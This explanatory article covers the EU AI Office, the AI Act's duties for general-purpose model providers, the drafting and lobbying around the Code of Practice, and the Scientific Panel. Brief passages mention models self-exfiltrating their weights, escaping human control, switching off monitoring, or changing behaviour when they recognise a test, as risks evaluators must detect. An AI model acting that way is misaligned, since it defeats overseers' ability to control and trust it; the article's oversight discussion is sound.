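# The EU AI Office and the AI safety community in Brussels

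## What the AI Office does and why it needs safety specialists

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises the companies behind the most capable AI models. It enforces parts of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, chiefly the chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of the Office's work is ordinary regulation, but it also judges whether a model could cause harm on a very large scale. The Commission had done little of this before, and the people who knew how to do it worked mostly in AI safety, a small research field concerned with severe harm from advanced AI.

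### How general-purpose models came into the law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about how AI is used. The Act still has that structure, with four tiers of rules, according to the National Law Review. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in areas like recruitment, credit and policing, and it requires chatbots and deepfakes to carry a disclosure. Systems in the last tier, such as spam filters, face almost no rules. When the Commission prepared the proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall in this tier, according to its answers to common questions about the Act.

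A model that can write code, draft a contract and explain a chemistry protocol has no single use to classify. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the finished law, the first draft did not cover general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them because generative AI was spreading rapidly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the national governments were still working on the text. They reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 and adopted the law on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force that August.

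The chapter they added applies to general-purpose models themselves, whatever anyone later does with them, while the Act's rules for AI systems depend on the context of use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, makes this distinction explicitly. Regulating the model itself is a large change for the regulator, because somebody has to judge what a model could do, often before anyone has done it.

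### What providers owe

The Act calls the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market the model's "provider", wherever the company is based. The legal definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which is hard to apply, so the Commission's guidelines offer a rough test. Under this test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

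*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out the duties of every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) public are exempt from documenting it for the AI Office and for those businesses, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

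A second layer of duties covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists what it has in mind: incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that slips out of human control, offensive hacking, the harmful manipulation of people, and dangers to fundamental rights. The extra duties stand in Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces with the legal definitions. The provider must:

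- evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise while the model is still in development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

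Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. The European Commission interprets the incident duty broadly, to include the theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of its provider's systems. Providers can show that they meet all these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, or by other means that they justify to the Commission.

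### The compute threshold

The Act uses the amount of computation spent on training to identify models that belong in the second layer. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, unless its provider shows otherwise. This threshold is a hundred times the rough one for a general-purpose model. In March 2025 the Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of training at this scale in the tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

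The legislators cared about capability and used computation as a proxy for it. In the recital that explains this choice, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they call computation "one of the relevant approximations". Its great advantage is that a provider can work it out in advance, so nobody has to wait for a finished model and then argue about how capable it is. Training needs months of planning and a reserved stock of chips, so the provider knows roughly how much computation it will use, and it has two weeks from that point to notify the Commission.

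The operation count can overstate or understate a model's capability, and the Act provides for both cases. A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to prove that it does not match the most advanced models. Evidence of good safeguards will generally not be enough, because the European Commission interprets the test as covering the risks the model presents without them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve. None of these decisions follows from the operation count, so each needs someone who can measure capability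 directly.

### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission set up the Office before the AI Act was final, through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the department for digital policy. The Office is therefore not a separate agency, and references to it in the Act are legally references to the Commission. Kroet (2024) described it at its launch as a restructuring of an existing Commission unit under Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997.

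The Office now has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page: Excellence in AI and Robotics, Regulation and Compliance, AI Safety, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. It also has a Lead Scientific Adviser and an adviser for international affairs. As the list suggests, the Office promotes AI in Europe as well as regulating it, and most of the units have little to do with supervising OpenAI or Google. Two units chiefly do that work. The Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that Regulation and Compliance contributes to investigations and sanctions, while AI Safety identifies systemic risks and possible ways to reduce them. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) noted that the AI Safety unit, coded CNECT A.3, also oversees the evaluation and testing of models.

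### Powers, dates and fines

Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them did not begin until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Office spent that year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission says remain its "first tool of choice".

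*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's escalating formal powers. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel issues a qualified alert, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts to do this and require access to the model through its API or source code. Under Article 93, the strongest of these powers, the Office can require a provider to mitigate a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases. The Office sent its first formal requests for information under Article 91 on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests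 for information*.

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the enforcement date for model providers alone. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the revised timetable for high-risk systems; the full calendar is now this:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the original list of prohibited practices |
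| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit |
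| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products such as medical devices |

The grace period to August 2027 can also cover models released after August 2025, because the European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. A release with a new name can therefore qualify if the run behind it produced a model that was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a release qualifies, since this may depend on unpublished details of the training.

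Sources disagree on the maximum fines. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum for a general-purpose AI provider at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some press reports give 7%, but that figure, or €35 million, is the maximum for prohibited practices. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) correctly applies it to the newest of these. Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or refuse access to a model. This looks like a mistake, because those amounts match the Act's general penalty for misleading the authorities, in Article 99. Article 101 sets the same maximum for obstructing the Office as for neglecting safety duties.

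### Why ordinary officials could not do the work

An experienced lawyer can check a copyright policy, but assessing the risk that a model might escape human control takes different expertise. The Act covers this risk in a recital that names "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models as a form of systemic risk.

Suppose a provider tests whether its new model would switch off its monitoring or copy itself to another server, and reports that the model did neither. An official at the AI Office has to decide how much this result shows about the model. The model may lack the ability. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, and a determined user would get much further. Or the model may have recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the records of what the model did, rebuild the experiment, try to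 draw out stronger performance, and know how comparable models behaved under the same conditions. The Act makes "the state of the art" the standard for a provider's evaluations, so the official also has to know the state of the art, which changes within months.

The Commission saw the gap early. In its decision of January 2024, it said it was necessary "to develop expertise and capabilities at Union level", and gave the Office the job of developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating models. But it expected to fill the Office's permanent posts by redeploying officials from within DG CNECT, which might have worked in other fields. When the Commission began to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, it had staff with years of experience in competition cases, as Christoph points out. For AI, it lacked a comparable group of people who had tested frontier models for dangerous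 behaviour.

Few such people existed anywhere, and most worked at the companies that train the models, in a few university groups, or at small non-profits such as METR in California, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. The company researchers knew the models best, but the Office was to supervise their employers. For independent judgement, the Commission had to rely largely on the universities and non-profits, or hire people away from the companies. It chose its Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, from the University of Oxford, where he worked on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems.

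People disagree about how far the Office has closed the gap. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Safety unit had over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In May 2026, Christoph still called the unit small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators "thinner still". Virkkunen and Christoph can both be right, because a background in cybersecurity is more useful for judging whether a model's weights are safe from theft than whether the model would try to deceive its testers.

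Besides safety specialists, the Office has reason to listen to digital-rights organisations and industry, since systemic risk includes threats to fundamental rights and companies bear the cost of every duty. Safety organisations are think tanks, research groups and campaigns whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, publishes a newsletter that follows the law's progress (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Digital-rights organisations defend privacy, equality, free expression and other fundamental rights against harmful uses of technology. One of them, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, supplies the co-chair for non-commercial views on the Advisory Forum, the Act's official body of stakeholders. Industry consists of the model providers, the many European firms that build on their models,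 and the trade associations that lobby for both.

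## How outside experts wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Act contains little detail on how providers should carry out their duties, and the Code of Practice supplies it. Commission officials appointed thirteen outside experts to write the Code instead of writing it themselves. The experts produced three drafts and a final text between October 2024 and July 2025, while about a thousand other participants commented. Most of the Code concerns systemic risk, so people from AI safety and governance research did much of the drafting.

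### The legal basis and the call for participants

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The Office may invite providers to help draw them up, and other groups may support the work, but the Act does not oblige the Office to include them. In their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts listed the article's other provisions. The Code had to be ready by 2 May 2025 and take account of international approaches. Signatories would report regularly on how they carried it out. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the 27 member states sit, would judge whether it was adequate. The Commission could then approve the Code through an implementing act, a legal decision that would give it general validity across the EU. The Commission and the Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate, and it remains voluntary.

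The Office published its call for participants on 30 July 2024, alongside a consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. They included model providers, companies that build on the models, trade associations, civil society, copyright holders and academics, with public bodies from around the world as observers. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, puts the number of approved organisations at nearly 400. The two numbers are compatible if many organisations sent several people.

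The Office split the participants into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every provider. The other three, which included nine of the thirteen experts, dealt only with models that carry systemic risk, which only a handful of companies provide. One of these groups covered how to identify and assess the risks, another how to reduce them by technical means, and the third how companies should organise themselves to manage them.

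### The thirteen experts

Each working group had a chair or two co-chairs, assisted by vice-chairs. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has the full list:

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
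| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Bengio, the best known of them, was a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who had become prominent for his warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by some thirty governments. Privitera, who runs the Berlin think tank KIRA Center, was a lead writer of the same report. Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Ziosi from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Reuel was a doctoral researcher at Stanford who worked on the technical side of AI governance. Rajkumar had helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, and Zacherl had worked there.

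Seven of the nine people responsible for the systemic-risk rules came from AI safety or governance research, or from a public institute doing that kind of work. The exceptions were Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, and Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford. In the transparency and copyright group, Peukert and Castets-Renard are law professors, Oliver is a computer scientist, and Bommasani studied the governance of large models at Stanford.

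The AI Office chose all thirteen from experts who had put themselves forward. In their opening statements, the chairs listed the criteria as expertise, experience, independence, and a balance of gender and geography. By the third draft, they had added that independence included having no financial interests. They did not mention a fee, so it is unclear from the statements whether the Commission paid them for the work. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the final text, the nine experts who wrote the safety chapter described themselves as independent, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

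### From first draft to final text

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, which drew 354 written responses |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, which drew 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, open for comment until 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |

The experts began work in October and had a first draft by mid-November. They admitted that it was light on detail, and they printed a box of open questions under many of its 22 measures. For instance, they did not yet know whether the Act's definition of a serious incident, which lawmakers wrote for AI systems, would suit general-purpose models.

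The draft's main idea was already in place, though. Each provider of a model with systemic risk would write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits those risks, and apply it in a report on each model. The framework would include the conditions for ending a model's development or withdrawing it. The experts suggested "if-then" rules, which would require certain safeguards if an assessment found that a model had a certain dangerous capability. Several leading companies had already adopted such policies voluntarily, and the experts acknowledged the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges by such companies, as one of their sources. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI's effects on society, later complained that the Code drew largely on what companies were already doing.

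The early text used the AI safety field's vocabulary. One of the six drafting principles was "Support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem". In the March 2025 version, the same principle referred to an ecosystem for "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI", which is the Commission's usual phrase. The substance changed less, as both versions separate deliberate misuse from unintended harm, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

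For the second draft, the experts reorganized the text into commitments, each with its own measures, and added a few sample performance indicators. They warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that nothing was settled. They might still remove suggestions they had adopted, and they might have left some passages unchanged only because they had not got to them yet.

The third draft was due in the week of 17 February and came out on 11 March. The experts had dropped the performance indicators and reduced the Code to 18 commitments, of which 16 applied only to models with systemic risk. Some were now quite exact, such as the requirement that providers protect unreleased model weights to RAND's SL3, a published security standard meant to keep out well-resourced attackers other than states. But the Ada Lovelace Institute found the safeguards "considerably diluted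 from the first draft", with fewer risks in scope and weaker protection for whistleblowers. The two drafts support the complaint about whistleblowers. Under the first, companies would set up internal reporting channels and protect the people who used them, while under the third they would only refrain from retaliation and remind staff once a year of an AI Office mailbox, if one existed.

The final text appeared ten weeks after the legal deadline, in three chapters with separate authors. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which contains the systemic-risk rules, lists nine authors.

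The experts' wording has since proved hard to change. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempts providers, in some circumstances, from keeping energy-consumption records that the Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission replied that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. On that view, thirteen people from outside the Commission settled the details of how companies can comply with an EU law, and the Commission could only accept or reject the whole Code.

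### How a participant's view could reach the text

Every participant could send written comments, with two weeks for the first draft, four weeks over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third. A company with a policy department could manage these deadlines, but many civil-society groups had one or two people following the whole process. A source at a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that Big Tech firms had more policy staff than all the civil-society organisations put together. The European Writers' Council complained to Henna Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure".

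Participants also met the experts online, in working groups and plenaries. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) described these as occasions to give verbal feedback, ask the chairs questions and answer polls. Participants, however, recalled having to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online tool in which others could vote them up, and said the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Some told Corporate Europe Observatory that the chairs or officials sometimes sidestepped controversial questions. Attendees could not unmute themselves, and Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said that there was no chat and that they could only react with emojis.

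Both accounts can be accurate. People could apply for speaking slots, but the deadline sometimes fell before the document under discussion had arrived. A vote on questions also favours subjects that many people care about, so a specialist with a technical objection to one measure would have had a better chance raising it in writing.

Participants also could not easily join forces. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

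Model providers had all these channels, and the AI Office also invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs because it considered them the Code's main addressees. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before anyone outside had seen a draft, and the Commission's timetable lists a fourth round for the end of March 2025. The Commission said in December that it would share the minutes with everyone in the plenary, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it had not.

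### The investigation of April 2025

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published their investigation at the end of April 2025. They had interviewed insiders, several of them anonymously, and obtained lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. They found that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of those invited to the provider workshops. Some European developers, such as Mistral AI, were also on the list.

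Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. The European Commission had announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned extra sessions for civil-society groups and for companies that build on the models. By then the structure of the Code was fixed, and van der Geest said the organisers told her and the others to expect only minor changes. Reporters Without Borders had left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, though one representative worried that their presence let the Commission claim their approval.

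Google had complained of the reverse in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". They were outnumbered, as the invited providers made up only about one in twelve of the approved organisations. But the experts decided what went into the text, rather than a majority vote, and an hour of discussion with them probably had more influence than a large number of emojis.

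The Commission rejected the criticism. According to Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had enjoyed "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own timetable, which lists workshops for providers alone. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, offered a better defence. He saw a possible compromise in which the Commission had let in civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given providers direct access in return. The experts also needed to know what the companies could do in practice, which only the companies could tell them.

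The investigation has stronger evidence of access than of access changing the Code. The evidence for the latter is more circumstantial, and much of it comes from the copyright rules. In their lobby papers, Google and Microsoft objected to a duty of "copyright due diligence" on datasets bought or taken from others, arguing that it would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft replaced this with a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and similarly softened a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright. The timing fits the investigators' explanation, but the experts may have found the objections persuasive, and national governments were also commenting. The third draft also demoted some fundamental-rights risks that the companies wanted to make optional, and digital-rights organisations opposed the text over this.

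Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. In June 2025, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had been holding bilateral meetings with the Commission and were the only participants to see the latest version of the text. Nemitz is a former Commission director and Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, so both knew the process well, but they were also campaigning for a strict Code. The US government also applied pressure through its mission to the EU, which in April sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

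### The complaint about the consultants

The experts also had help from a consortium that the AI Office had hired to manage the drafting process, a decision covered in MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*. The consortium consisted of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

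Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave Wavestone a partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

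The two campaign groups said they would file a complaint with the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 4 June 2025. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have refused them the contract. They pointed to a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman warned the Commission about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market. The Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

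How serious this is depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said they handled communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising is the sensitive task because whoever condenses several hundred submissions has some influence over what the drafters notice. Nobody has produced evidence that the consultants slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, thought such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but called them potentially problematic from a democratic point of view.

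No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that Anjinho had three AI inquiries open when she presented her annual report for 2025, and that none concerned the consultants. The one inquiry about the Code was the energy-records case, which she opened on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026).

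### One clause through four texts: independent evaluation

The debate over the external evaluation clause was about whether a provider may test its own model for systemic risks and report the result, or must also let qualified outsiders test it. A company that wants to find its model safe may stop testing too early, and outside evaluators have less reason to do so. But outside evaluators need access to an unreleased model, which companies are reluctant to give.

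The experts' first draft favoured scrutiny by outsiders. Under Measure 17, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or by suitable third parties. After release, signatories would give independent researchers enough access and resources to study the model, and assure them that the company would not retaliate against legitimate research. The experts recognised that "sufficient" and "appropriate" left much open, and asked participants who would count as an appropriate evaluator, when outside testing might do more harm than good, and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

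The third draft seems to have tightened the second draft's rule on external assessment, judging by the Ada Lovelace Institute's reaction. The institute was unhappy with much of the third draft, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment, which it called "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny". Under Commitment II.11, providers would obtain independent assessments, including model evaluations, before placing a model on the market, unless the model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". The dispute was therefore no longer about whether outsiders should test models, but about which models could be exempt. After release, providers would also help outsiders carry out more exploratory tests.

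A representative of a non-profit on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had resisted external evaluation, though far less fiercely than they resisted the copyright rules. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, makes a legal and a practical argument against requiring it. The legal argument is that the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not prescribe who does it, and Recital 114 mentions both internal and external testing. The practical argument is that the science of evaluation is young, there are few qualified assessors, and nobody has agreed criteria for telling a valid external test from a poor one, so a compulsory test might use up scarce staff and money without making anyone safer.

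The paper proposed that the Code should encourage, not require, outside assessment, and only when the model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it, and a qualified assessor was available. It also opposed the draft's emphasis on giving evaluators deep access to a model, and its suggestion that they hold qualifications such as a PhD.

The legal argument has some force, because the Code is supposed to explain the Act, not extend it. But signing is voluntary, which weakens the argument: a provider that prefers internal testing can decline to sign and try to show the AI Office that this is good enough. The practical argument is stronger, because evaluators were scarce and a rushed test by a weak one could give false reassurance. The condition about expertise is the least convincing part of the proposal. The largest developers, whose models carry the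 most risk, could nearly always say they had the expertise, so they would rarely need an outside evaluator. The condition also treats outside testing as a substitute for skill, when much of the value of outside testing lies in its independence.

The final text kept the requirement, with two exceptions. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter says signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model unless they can demonstrate that it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or they cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The test for similarity includes comparable performance on benchmarks.

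This result only partly matches the industry paper. Outside evaluation stayed compulsory, and providers did not get an exemption for having their own experts. But the two exceptions look much like the paper's other two conditions, except that the paper gave them as reasons to use an evaluator and the exceptions make them reasons not to. The resemblance does not prove that industry wrote the exceptions, since the third draft already had one for safe models and the experts had worried about the supply of evaluators since the first draft.

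The exceptions could matter a good deal. A company that releases several similar models a year might need outside evaluators for only the first. While good evaluators are scarce, a provider can truthfully say it could not find one, so the clause will have more effect if independent testing organisations grow.

### Who signed

The experts needed the companies' signatures, and the companies knew it. One civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without those signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was wrong to measure the Code's success by signatures, because providers could then ask for a weaker text and threaten not to sign. They wanted the Commission to consider adopting the Code by legal act, whether or not the companies agreed.

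A provider that signs the Code does not have to devise and defend its own method of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the Commission and the AI Board accepted the Code as covering the duties in Articles 53 and 55. However, the drafters stated in the preamble to the third draft that adherence would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works towards applying the Code consistently. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company can sign at any time, and that it can leave out the safety chapter if it has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one.

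Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, as Kroet reported on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 full signatories:

- from the large US technology companies and AI developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER;
- from Europe's better-known developers, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Mistral AI and Pleias;
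- and AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA and Open Hippo.

A few smaller signatories have disappeared from the European Commission's list. Accexible, for example, was listed in April 2026 but not in September, and the Commission gives no reason on the page. These losses probably matter little for the safety chapter, because so few companies train models with systemic risk. The signatures of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a few others with models at or near the frontier matter most for that chapter.

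xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter. It therefore accepts the part of the Code with the heaviest duties, including outside evaluation, and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper. Nemitz and Oueslati date its decision to February 2025, five months before the Code was final, but Corporate Europe Observatory describes Meta's position as a refusal to sign unless the Code changed significantly. When Meta confirmed its refusal, it said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The major Chinese developers have not signed either. If any of these companies place general-purpose models on the EU market, the AI Office has to assess whatever other evidence of compliance they offer.

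## The Scientific Panel

The AI Office can call on the Scientific Panel to help judge evidence of that kind. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. The panel mostly gives advice, but it also has one formal power, which is to send the Office a qualified alert about a model. The Office must respond to such an alert. At least eleven of the panel's members became known for their work at safety organisations.

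### Who may serve

Article 68 of the AI Act creates the panel and sets its tasks. Members advise the AI Office on which models carry systemic risk, help it develop benchmarks and other evaluation methods, and assist national authorities that ask for support. Under the article, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, they may neither "seek nor take instructions from anyone". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. It allows up to 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms that the Commission can renew.

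Members must be independent of AI companies. The regulation bars them from working for, or having a contract with, a provider of any AI system or general-purpose model if this could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) was stricter and ruled out any such contract. The difference matters because many of the best candidates have had some tie to industry, such as a research grant or paid work trying to make a model misbehave. Both texts concern the expert's own ties, and neither directly settles whether someone can serve if their employer tests models for OpenAI under contract.

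The Commission relies mainly on disclosure to deal with such ties. Applicants had to declare their jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and board seats of the past five years, along with any research support that they or their institutions had received. They also had to declare current investments and relevant interests of close family. The Commission must publish the members' declarations and can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. Past work for a provider does not disqualify applicants, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

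Each EU country should have one to three nationals on the panel, and so should Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission may leave a country out if nobody qualified applies, or if including every country would leave gaps in expertise. When two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

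Membership is unpaid. The European Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, and only if they serve as rapporteur (the person in charge of a task) or as one of the rapporteur's two contributors. It also reimburses travel. The Commission expects members to attend meetings regularly, prepare for them and comment on documents.

### From the call to the appointments

The Commission adopted the regulation in March 2025 and opened applications on 16 June. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight fields. The fields covered much of the AI safety research agenda. Examples included safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), deceptive behaviour, self-replication and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

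Applications closed on 14 September. Zenner (2025) reported hundreds of them in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and worked on the negotiations over the Act. He blamed the national quotas on the member states, whose approval the Commission had needed for the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to advise on the most advanced models, and he urged the Commission to use the exceptions.

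Zenner thought earlier European expert groups had produced mixed results because their members were generalists who followed public-service debates but didn't work closely with the technology. He wanted independent evaluators who had found dangerous capabilities in models while working outside the leading companies. He also wanted people in their twenties and thirties who would do the work, as he thought the vice-chairs had done for the Code of Practice.

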